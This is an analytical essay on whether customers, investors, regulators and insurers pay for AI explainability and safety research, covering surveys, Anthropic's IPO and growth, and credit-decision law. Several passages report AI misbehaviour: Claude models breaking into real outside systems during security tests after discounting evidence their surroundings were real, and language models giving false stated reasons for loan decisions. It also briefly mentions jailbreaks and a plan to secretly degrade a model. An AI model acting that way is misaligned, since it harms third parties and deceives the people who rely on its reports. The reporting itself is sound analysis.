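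A company can avoid the conflict by leaving the model's original reasoning alone and polishing a separate summary for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do something close to this, and it gives their safety teams better text to monitor than reasoning shaped by customers' preferences. But customers can't compare the summary with the original, so they have to trust the company. An independent auditor with access to both could check a sample for them, if the company were willing to risk showing the original reasoning to an outsider.

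## What decides which AI model a company buys, and does a safety reputation count?

Many of the developers who complained about Gemini's hidden reasoning were using a free tool, but companies bring in most of the money. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If those customers preferred models they could inspect, or suppliers known for safety, their demand could fund safety research even though few consumers read explanations.

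Business buyers mostly say they choose AI for how well it does the job, how it fits their systems, how it handles their data and what it costs. Some also want explanations, especially people who have to defend a figure to colleagues. There is much less evidence that a safety reputation wins customers. Anthropic has built its public identity on safety, but its growth has followed the quality of its models, especially at coding, more closely than its safety work.

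### What buyers say in surveys

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, publishes a yearly survey of business buyers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 executives, mostly at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. An outside research company chose them from its own database rather than at random, so their firms may be further ahead with AI than most.

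Of these executives, 54% said that reasoning models had sped up their company's adoption of language models. Their reasons included faster results, less work on prompts, better integration with internal systems, and "higher trust through accuracy and explainability". Wang and colleagues don't give the question's wording or say how many executives mentioned each reason. The last reason also combines accuracy and explainability, so we can't tell how many of the 54% cared about explanations.

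Of these companies, 78% regularly used OpenAI's models, although OpenAI let customers read only a summary of its hosted models' reasoning. More than a third of the companies preferred closed models, which customers can't download or examine from the inside without the seller's help, and that share had risen steadily since March 2024. They cited how quickly closed models improve, a shortage of AI staff, and data security. Many of these executives seem to have found a summary sufficient for whatever they meant by explainability.

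Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports what 876 decision-makers look for in an AI supplier:

| Criterion | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Expertise and experience with AI | 52% |
| Data handling and privacy controls | 51% |
| Price | 45% |
| Deployment and support | 43% |
| Expected time until it pays off | 42% |
| Speed of implementation | 39% |
| Model development and customisation | 36% |
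| The supplier's technology | 33% |
| Expertise in regulatory compliance | 17% |

These figures add up to 358%, so buyers chose about 3.6 criteria each on average. None of the criteria concerns explanations. Either the questionnaire didn't offer that option or too few buyers chose it for Futurum to mention, and only the second possibility would weaken the market case.

Futurum's figures also don't fully support its headline. Buyers could choose both expertise and price, and didn't have to say how much more they would pay for an expert supplier. Futurum sells research and marketing services, and AI suppliers would presumably like to read that customers put expertise before price.

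More people cite explainability when they are asked about risk. In a 2024 survey described in McKinsey's *Building AI trust*, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% were working to reduce it. So more than half of those who called it a key risk (at least 23 of every 40) were not working to reduce it.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when companies notice a gap like this. The gap could mean that companies care less than they say, but some may have looked for a remedy and found nothing worth buying. Others may have kept AI away from any decision they would have to explain, which reduces the risk without funding any research.

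Dataiku's *Beyond Adoption* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with 57% of chief executives worried that poor explainability could cause a crisis of customer trust. Dataiku sells software for building and managing AI systems, and the executives could agree without committing to do or spend anything.

Explanations are less prominent when managers describe what they want in their own words. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, surveyed 123 senior managers, most of whom were already using AI. They wanted tools that connect to their existing systems and specialize in a particular field, such as law or recruiting. They also wanted AI that finishes whole tasks without waiting for a person, so nobody would read an explanation before the AI acts. Yen runs a venture capital firm that invests in companies selling to businesses, and her article is advice to their founders.

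About 70% of Yen's managers didn't measure what AI did for their company. Without measurements, a company can't tell whether explanations are worth the time they take to read. It may then buy based on a demonstration or a recommendation, and Yen reports that trusted referrals still help sellers reach customers.

### What companies mean by trust

Buyers use the word trust for several requirements, and a supplier can meet most of them without making its model easier to understand.

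| Requirement | What a buyer might ask | What a supplier can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Could an outsider trick the system into sending out our files? | Limits on access, simulated attacks |
| Privacy | Who keeps our data, and for how long? | Contract terms, controls on storage |
| Reliability | How often is it wrong or unavailable? | Tests on the buyer's own cases, service guarantees |
| Explainability | Why did it turn down this insurance claim? | Reasons, records, possibly interpretability research |

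In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of the executives preferred products from established suppliers when they were available, partly because they trusted those suppliers. They trusted a company they already knew, such as Microsoft, rather than a model they understood. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the AI companies, up from about 40% in March 2024, which Wang and colleagues take as another sign of trust. The executives also cited data security as a reason to prefer closed models. A buyer can gain that kind of confidence from a good contract and two years without a data leak.

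Yen's managers tolerated almost no errors in finance, law and compliance, and wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before they committed to it. Both are demands for reliability, which a supplier can satisfy with a trial. The buyer would also learn more about accuracy from a trial than from most explanations.

Interpretability research could still help with any of these requirements. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations might detect that somebody is tricking the model into leaking files. But the customer pays for fewer leaks and doesn't care how the supplier prevents them. If an ordinary filter on the model's inputs and outputs works as well and costs less, the supplier will use that instead. Demand for security therefore funds interpretability only where it works better or costs less than the alternatives.

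### What factories would pay for a chatbot that explains itself

Academic researchers who study business buyers have less commercial interest in the results, though they also rely on hypothetical purchases. *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry* (Berger and von Garrel, 2023), funded by the German research ministry, reports an experiment in which 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers chose a chatbot for their staff. The chatbot would handle requests such as arranging a meeting or showing how much material was in stock. Each participant saw ten sets of three offers, picked the best in each set, and said whether they would buy it. About three quarters of the participants actually helped to choose their company's software.

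The offers differed in five features. The researchers attached a price to each version of each feature and added these prices to a base charge of €25 per 1,000 requests. The explanation and reliability features worked like this:

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None: €25 | Basic statistical explanation: €50 | The model explains its own conclusions: €100 |
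| Reliability | 89–90%: €25 | 94–95%: €25 | 99%: €75 |

The managers valued 99% reliability very highly. They also preferred the fullest level of explanation to the cheaper ones, and Berger and von Garrel conclude that the managers were willing to pay €100 per 1,000 requests for it.

However, €100 is the price the researchers had chosen, and the managers' choices support a slightly different claim. Suppose a full explanation is worth *F* euros to a buyer and an unexplained model is worth *N*. After paying, the buyer is left with *F* − 100 or *N* − 25. A buyer who prefers the full explanation must therefore have

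*F* − 100 > *N* − 25, so *F* − *N* > 75

A full explanation was worth at least €75 more to the managers than none, but it could have been worth €80 or €300. The researchers can't narrow this down because a full explanation always added the same amount to the price in their offers. By the same reasoning, 99% reliability was worth at least €50 more than 90%. These minimums don't show which improvement the managers valued more in euros.

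Even €75 is a large share of the €450 that the best-liked package cost. The German consumers in König and colleagues' study gave up explanations to avoid minor costs, so businesses may be more promising customers. But the managers in Berger and von Garrel's study weren't spending their company's money, and half of them said they would buy something in all ten rounds. Berger and von Garrel acknowledge that their prices may have been too low, which would have given the managers little reason to turn anything down.

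The managers also based their choice on a label rather than an actual explanation. The paper's sample screen describes the best option as "Inferential conclusion of the algorithm (high)", and a manager might reasonably pick whichever option has "high" next to it. The researchers submitted their paper in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants probably had little experience of a chatbot that could write fluent reasons for anything.

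The cost experts at the German carmaker mostly preferred simpler models to the most accurate one, and their preference gives a better idea of which businesses want explanations and why. Hammann and Wouters trace it to task uncertainty, the gap between the information a job needs and the information available. When the gap is wide, people want to question a model. Hammann and Wouters report this effect for four of the five circumstances they expected to matter. The exception is whether the company had an earlier version of the product to compare with.

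The cost of a mistake, which wasn't one of the five, may have the opposite effect. Hammann and Wouters cite a 2019 study by Baryannis and colleagues in which expensive errors could make people care more about accuracy relative to explanation. A company selling explainable AI might therefore do better by targeting people who argue over estimates, such as budget planners and insurance underwriters, than by targeting everyone whose mistakes are costly.

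Such customers may still pay for very little research. The carmaker's experts got their explanations from old, cheap methods. If companies' spending followed the same preference, some of the money would go to simple models rather than to research on understanding complicated ones.

### What Anthropic told investors

Some investors believe that a safety reputation already wins customers. Inter Capital argues that Anthropic's legal structure and steady publication of safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check suppliers' governance and how explainable their products are. In the same passage, it cites survey figures for its claims about Claude's coding but none for the effect of safety. Defence is also a strange example, since the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

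Anthropic made its own account of its business public in October 2026 by filing a prospectus, which a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most ever for a first sale, and trading began on 19 November. Investors may have bought the shares for the company's growth, regardless of why customers buy Claude.

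Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the latter filed two days before trading began, both open by linking the company's structure to its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors.

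These protections matter most when safety costs the company money. If customers reliably rewarded safe behaviour, ordinary shareholders would have a financial reason to support it, and Anthropic would have less need for a trust to defend it.

The prospectus also describes how the company's safety positions could hurt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its views on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company might face investigations, lose out on government contracts, or have trouble getting staff visas. It still expects to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

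Talking openly about danger also carries legal risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A competitor that made no such statements would not give its opponents the same material.

Chakravorti puts the risk section at about 30% of the filing, which is a reason not to read too much into any one warning. Shareholders can sue a company that failed to mention a danger, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. The warnings describe how safety could lose business for Anthropic, but they don't show that it has lost more business than it has brought in.

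Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to look like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic doubted that investors would see expensive safety work as good for sales.

### What Anthropic's growth followed

Anthropic gained business customers faster than any other leading AI company between May 2025 and January 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. By then, 44% of the companies they surveyed used Claude regularly. A safety reputation or better models could explain this, but each would lead to a different pattern of use.

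OpenAI led in customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Concern about safety doesn't seem to explain this split, since a company worried about safety would presumably care about it at least as much when a chatbot talks to customers as when a model helps programmers. The executives said they had adopted Claude for software development and data analysis because its abilities had improved so quickly. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the safety explanation, though, because OpenAI had the advantage of entering customer support first.

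Anthropic's customers also seem to choose it for performance more than for reputation. Three quarters of them were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, while 46% of OpenAI's customers were using the latest GPT-5.2 models. Customers who wanted the best performance would choose the newest models, but those who came for Anthropic's reputation could have saved money by using an older model from the same company.

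Independent measures of coding support this explanation. PitchBook based part of its high rating of Anthropic on SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models solve problems in real software. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6%. Inter Capital puts Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI.

Coding customers can also test a program without understanding the model that wrote it, so Anthropic won much of its business from buyers who had less reason than most to pay for interpretability.

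Low prices probably helped Anthropic, but they don't explain why it gained on OpenAI, which subsidised its customers even more heavily. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of use from Claude and $14,000 worth from Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

According to Stratechery, a newsletter about technology businesses, Anthropic's concern for safety appeals to researchers, who get to build extremely powerful AI while belonging to the company that worries about the dangers. OpenAI was divided over its purpose and lost many talented people to Anthropic. The safety reputation then brings in customers indirectly, because talented researchers build the better models that customers pay for.

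Stratechery gives no hiring figures, and researchers also choose jobs for high pay and interesting work. But the argument is stronger in one respect than the usual claim about customers, because AI researchers can judge a supplier's safety research more easily than customers can, by reading the papers and asking friends inside the company. If Anthropic had to do serious safety work to recruit these researchers, competition for staff could lead it to fund research that customers would never have asked for.

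This would be a fragile source of money. It depends on how many researchers care about safety and how much pay they would give up for it. It also works best for a company that stands out from its competitors, so each company would benefit less if all of them did the same.

### When safety measures reach the customer

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He calls this poor growth by Anthropic's standards, though it would be strong for almost any other company.

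Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors'. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. But Astra came out in September, so it had only a few weeks to affect the quarter. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

He lists one safety measure among Anthropic's problems. When the company released its Fable model, it announced that it would keep the data from all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to stop jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. So a measure meant to make the model safer conflicted with privacy, which half of Futurum's buyers had named as a criterion for choosing a supplier.

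Stratechery treated the new policy as a test and predicted that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the data if few customers left. Neither Stratechery nor Mowshowitz gives a figure for customers lost, and the loss would be hard to detect in total revenue. If the policy cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue, then without it the company would have taken in $17.7 billion and grown by 53% instead of 45%. An outsider could easily attribute a difference of that size to a summer slowdown or a disappointing model.

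Another safeguard would have made Fable harder for some customers to understand. Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies' development of dangerous AI, so it planned to secretly weaken Fable when someone used it to build advanced language models. One method was to alter the model's activations, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did when they reversed mortgage decisions. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of use, but customers would have had no way to know whether Anthropic had deliberately caused a bad answer.

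After the plan caused controversy, Anthropic changed it. Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. Customers got more openness by objecting to a safety measure that relied on techniques from interpretability research. This suggests that a company can use such research against its customers' wishes as well as for their benefit.

Safety concerns also made Fable unavailable to all customers for a time. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted by Stratechery. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Businesses that had built products on Fable lost access to the model that day, and the prospectus lists the return of such controls as a risk.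 Buyers who care about reliability might therefore spread their work across suppliers, even if they admire Anthropic's caution.

### Did customers leave after the Pentagon dispute or the break-ins?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

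Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in the legal fight that followed, finding in August that the government had retaliated against it. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute clearly threatened Anthropic's government business, but the agencies were following a presidential order, so their decisions don't show what customers prefer. Private companies had a choice. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere, or demand extra protection in their contracts. It presented these as possibilities, not losses that had already happened.

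Revenue rose by 45% in a single quarter several months after the dispute began, so if many private customers left, others more than replaced their spending. There could still have been a sizeable reaction among customers. Some may have admired Anthropic for standing firm while others avoided it to stay on good terms with the government, and the effects on total revenue could have cancelled out.

PitchBook's estimate of customer loyalty has a similar weakness. It put Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% in June 2026, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 million one year would spend $140 million the next, even counting those who left and spent nothing. But customers responsible for $10 million of the original $100 million could have left in protest, and retention would still be 140% if the rest spent 56% more. When companies are using much more AI every year, growth can hide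 a lot of departures. PitchBook also made its estimate from outside the company, before Anthropic had published its accounts.

A second test came between late July and early September, when Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

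We might expect news like this to hurt a company known for safety more than other companies. The disclosures came during the slow third quarter and could have contributed to it, although Mowshowitz doesn't list them among his explanations. Customers with long contracts couldn't leave immediately, so some of the effect might appear only when those contracts come up for renewal.

Customers also had few obviously safer suppliers. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests too. A disclosure is evidence of both a failure and a willingness to report failures. Buyers who simply counted disclosed incidents would favour the company that investigated and published least. A safety reputation can fund research only if buyers can tell whether a company is careful or just doesn't report its failures.

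To find out whether customers moved, a researcher could compare spending on Claude with spending on competing models before and after one of these events. The difference in growth would probably overstate Claude's loss, because customers who leave Claude probably go to a competitor. Suppose spending on each starts at $100 million and grows over the next six months by 20% for Claude and 26% for its competitors. A shift of $3 million would account for the whole six-point gap, because it would lower Claude's growth by three points and raise the competitors' growth by three. If Anthropic had also released an unpopular model during those months, the gap would include the spending lost because of that model.

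The researcher would need to measure spending, not just the number of customers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three suppliers. Such a company could react to bad news by sending Claude a third less work, but it would still count as a customer if it kept its contract.

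## How far do law and liability create demand for explanation?

The law can require companies to buy explanations they would never otherwise pay for. A US lender that refuses someone consumer credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, so it needs a way to produce reasons even if it doesn't find them useful. Demand created by law could be a steadier source of money than demand from customers who skip free explanations or fear what they will reveal.

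The law creates demand for explanation, but mostly for reasons an applicant can use and records a regulator can read. None of the main US and EU rules on lending requires anyone to examine a model's internal computations. Staff at some banks study those computations anyway, partly because they expect regulators to ask harder questions.

Suppose a lender's AI refuses someone a loan in December 2026. These are the main rules that could apply:

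| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The main reasons for the refusal | In force |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An explanation of how an automated system used the borrower's data | In force |
| EU AI Act | AI that lenders can interpret, and an explanation of its role in the decision | Most duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| US guidance on model risk | Evidence that a bank tests and understands its models | In use since April 2026, but voluntary, and excludes generative AI |

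### The refusal letter in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the borrower its decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons for an adverse decision to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, which America's Credit Unions wrote for its members, notes that citing only internal policies or a low score isn't enough.

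This is a limited demand for faithfulness, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the borrower. The letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the borrower had moved too recently. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the borrower.

Many lenders can find the reasons with simple arithmetic. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the borrower's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 600:

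| Factor | Average among people who just passed | This borrower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 180 | 130 | −50 |
| Length of residence | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Credit history | 220 | 210 | −10 |
| Employment | 140 | 180 | +40 |
| Total | 600 | 560 | −40 |

The letter would give debts relative to income as the first reason and length of residence as the second. The lender may use any other method that produces substantially similar results. It can also use the regulation's sample letters. Proper use of the standard ones satisfies the duty to give reasons, according to the copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile.

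These duties have already influenced how companies build models. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that US credit-reporting law pushed Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that give clearer reasons for a score. This derived demand paid for research, but the goal was to build models that produce better reasons to put in letters, not to understand language models.

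According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew two circulars about refusal letters in May 2025, including one on decisions made by complex algorithms. The withdrawal did not change the regulation itself, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons for refusals.

A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes. Under that test, a lender could break the law unintentionally, through a neutral-looking practice that hurt one group more than others. Lenders now have less reason to search their models for such effects. Mortgage lenders still have some reason to, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws haven't changed, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But lenders don't need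 interpretability research to look for unequal effects, because they can compare approval rates.

### Does opacity block AI in mortgage lending?

Regulation B requires US lenders to give accurate reasons for denying credit and leaves them to find those reasons, but it doesn't ban models that people can't understand. Amodei's claim that the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment is therefore too strong as a description of US law.

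The claim is more convincing for a language model that decides alone. The regulation makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify the real reasons can't write a lawful letter. A language model processes the whole application, and any sentence might affect the result, so the lender has no list of scored factors to compare with an average. The lender also can't safely copy the model's stated reason into the letter, because that reason may be false, as it was in the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied.

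Rerunning a mortgage application with changed details tests only the changes the lender thinks of, so a reliable way to read the model's reasons from its activations would in principle be worth money to the lender.

The lender has cheaper options, though. It can use a language model to extract income and debts from documents, then let an ordinary scoring formula make the decision and supply the reasons. It can also have an employee decide, in which case the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. Both arrangements let the lender use AI in mortgage lending without anyone understanding the AI's internal computations.

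These alternatives limit what the lender would pay to make it lawful for the language model to decide. If using the model would earn $2 million a year more than using the formula, the lender would pay at most $2 million a year. If the formula predicts repayment just as well, the lender would pay nothing.

### The €10 phone contract

Europe's leading case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically judged that she couldn't afford it. Yet Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score and other information suggesting that her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

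A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she should receive much more: the data about her, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A company can't satisfy this right by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse because its system is too complex to explain.

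The judges suggested that the national court could accept a statement of how different personal data would have changed the result. The refused borrower might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if their debts had been €4,000 lower. The lender can find that figure by changing the debts and running the model again. Ramon and colleagues found that people are most open to this kind of explanation when they are refused.

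European law gives companies more reason to care whether an explanation is true, because outsiders may check it. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which then decides how much the borrower may see. The court or authority would be checking the scoring procedure, however, and the judgment doesn't require evidence from a model's activations.

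The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. An earlier ruling makes it harder for a lender to get around this by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

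### The AI Act's later start

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this duty and most others for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, and National Law Review confirms that this date applies to credit assessment.

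Article 86 gives borrowers themselves a right to an explanation (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. A lender might answer that its AI estimated the risk of default, an employee reviewed the estimate, and high debts were the main reason for the decision. The lender would need good records of its procedure to write this, but would not need new scientific research.

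The borrower may be unable to use Article 86 in December 2026, even though the article is outside the chapter that legislators postponed. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* lists its original start date of 2 August 2026. But Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already in use before the postponed chapter starts comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. On a plain reading, this exempts the lender's current system from Article 86 too, so the borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR. The rule also gives lenders a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems.

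### Bank guidance that leaves out language models

Refusal letters and privacy rights protect borrowers, while guidance on model risk is meant to protect banks from losses from bad models. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, and the new version comes closest of the rules discussed here to requiring interpretability. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that, when a bank checks whether a model's design makes sense, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may sometimes be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. A bank can therefore compare its model with another one instead of using interpretability measures.

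The guidance leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a loan-scoring model made of thousands of small decision rules but not a language model doing the same job, even though the language model is harder to understand. The regulators still expect banks to have suitable controls on the excluded systems, but let the banks decide what those are.

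Even for the models it covers, the guidance is voluntary. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Demand for explanation could grow if regulators go further. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a separate OCC report listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI and said that banks might expand their use of generative AI for important financial decisions. A bank planning to do that has a reason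 to prepare for regulators' questions before any rule requires it to answer them.

### Researchers inside Barclays

In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, applied mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance. They expect it to help AI systems comply with changing financial regulations, and they also connect it with detecting fraud, reducing bias and checking models. They believed they were the first to apply it in finance, but *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already explored its use in financial services.

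One of the tools they discuss is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to look for features, meaning combinations of a model's artificial neurons that correspond to concepts people recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes.

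Suppose a bank had found a feature in its model that became active whenever the model processed information about religion. If that feature became active during a loan assessment, the system could pass the case to an employee. The feature's activity wouldn't prove that religion had affected the decision, so the bank could then weaken the feature and rerun the case to see whether the decision changed.

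Tatsat and Shater have continued this work, and their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability was the subject of an October 2026 podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

The work by Barclays' staff is good evidence that demand from a regulated industry can extend to research into models' internal computations. It is weaker evidence that this demand can fund much of that research, because the staff adapted methods that AI laboratories and academics had already largely developed. They also wrote that mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet widely adopted. A bank also needs an open model or the seller's help to use these methods.

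Governments could create much more demand by requiring companies to inspect their models' internals. Amodei argued against this in 2025 because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### When compulsory explanation helps or hurts

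Economists have also asked whether forcing companies to explain their AI would benefit customers. Mohammadi and colleagues built a mathematical model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Both companies sell a product that uses AI, such as a loan. A policy-maker wants to maximise total welfare, which is the companies' profits plus the customers' benefits. The game has four steps:

1. The policy-maker sets a level of explanation, *ξ*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
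2. Under an optional rule, each company offers that level or no explanation. Under a compulsory rule, both must offer it.
3. Each company chooses the quality of its product.
4. Each company sets a price, and every customer buys from one of them.

Apart from a fixed amount that is the same for both products, a customer's benefit from buying is

*θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*

Here *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much the customer values quality, and *p* is the price. *d* is how far the company's kind of explanation is from the kind that suits this customer, and *t* is how much a bad fit matters. Quality costs the company *βq*², while explanations cost it nothing.

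Fuller explanations help customers by reducing the harm from a bad fit. They also make the two products more alike, so the companies have to compete harder on price. Customers like low prices, but the companies need enough revenue to cover the cost of quality.

For example, suppose *t* is $72, *β* is 1/72, and the companies explain their decisions in different ways. When customers divide mainly by their taste in explanations, each company serves half the market at a price of *t*(1 − *ξ*) and spends 50 cents on quality for every customer in the market.

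| Compulsory level of explanation | Price | Each company's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $36.00 | $17.50 |
| 90% | $7.20 | $3.10 |
| 100% | $0 | −$0.50 |

Raising the level from 50% to 90% increases total welfare by $7.20 per customer. Above about 98.6%, the companies lose money, and if they leave the market, nobody gets the product.

If both companies explain their decisions in the same way, the limit can be much lower. With these numbers, the market has no stable outcome above a level of about 44%, so the model can't predict whether customers would be harmed above that level.

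Requiring full explanations gives the highest welfare when *βt* is below 4/9, meaning that quality is cheap or customers don't much mind a bad fit. But when *βt* is low enough, both companies would offer full explanations even if they were optional, so requiring them adds nothing. Compulsion helps more when customers care a lot about explanations and the policy-maker requires only partial ones. The paper's title is therefore more alarming than its results, which show that compulsory explanation usually leaves society at least as well off.

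The model also leaves out the people whom refusal letters are meant to help, because every customer in it buys a product and nobody is refused. It assumes that explanations are truthful and free to produce, which fits language models poorly.

### What liability and insurers reward

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company spend money on safety even where no rule specifies how. But it mainly gives the company a reason to reduce failures that lead to successful claims. Suppose a lender has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. An interpretability tool that cut the chance to 1.5% would save $25,000 a year, and so would ordinary testing that had the same effect. As with security, the lender would pay for whichever was cheaper.

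Interpretability could be worth more where nobody knows how likely a failure is. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of past ones, but it has little history for a new AI model. If it thinks the chance of that $5 million failure could be from 1% to 5%, the expected claims range from $50,000 to $250,000 a year, and it may price the policy near the top of that range. Evidence from inside the model that the true figure is close to 1% could save the lender up to $200,000. But the insurer would have to trust that evidence, and it might find a year of use without failures more persuasive.

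Insurers have so far shown little sign of asking for this kind of evidence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though few people used the technology in 2021. Standard insurance policies still leave large gaps in their cover for it. An insurer that doesn't cover a failure has no reason to reward a company for preventing it, and the company bears the whole risk itself.

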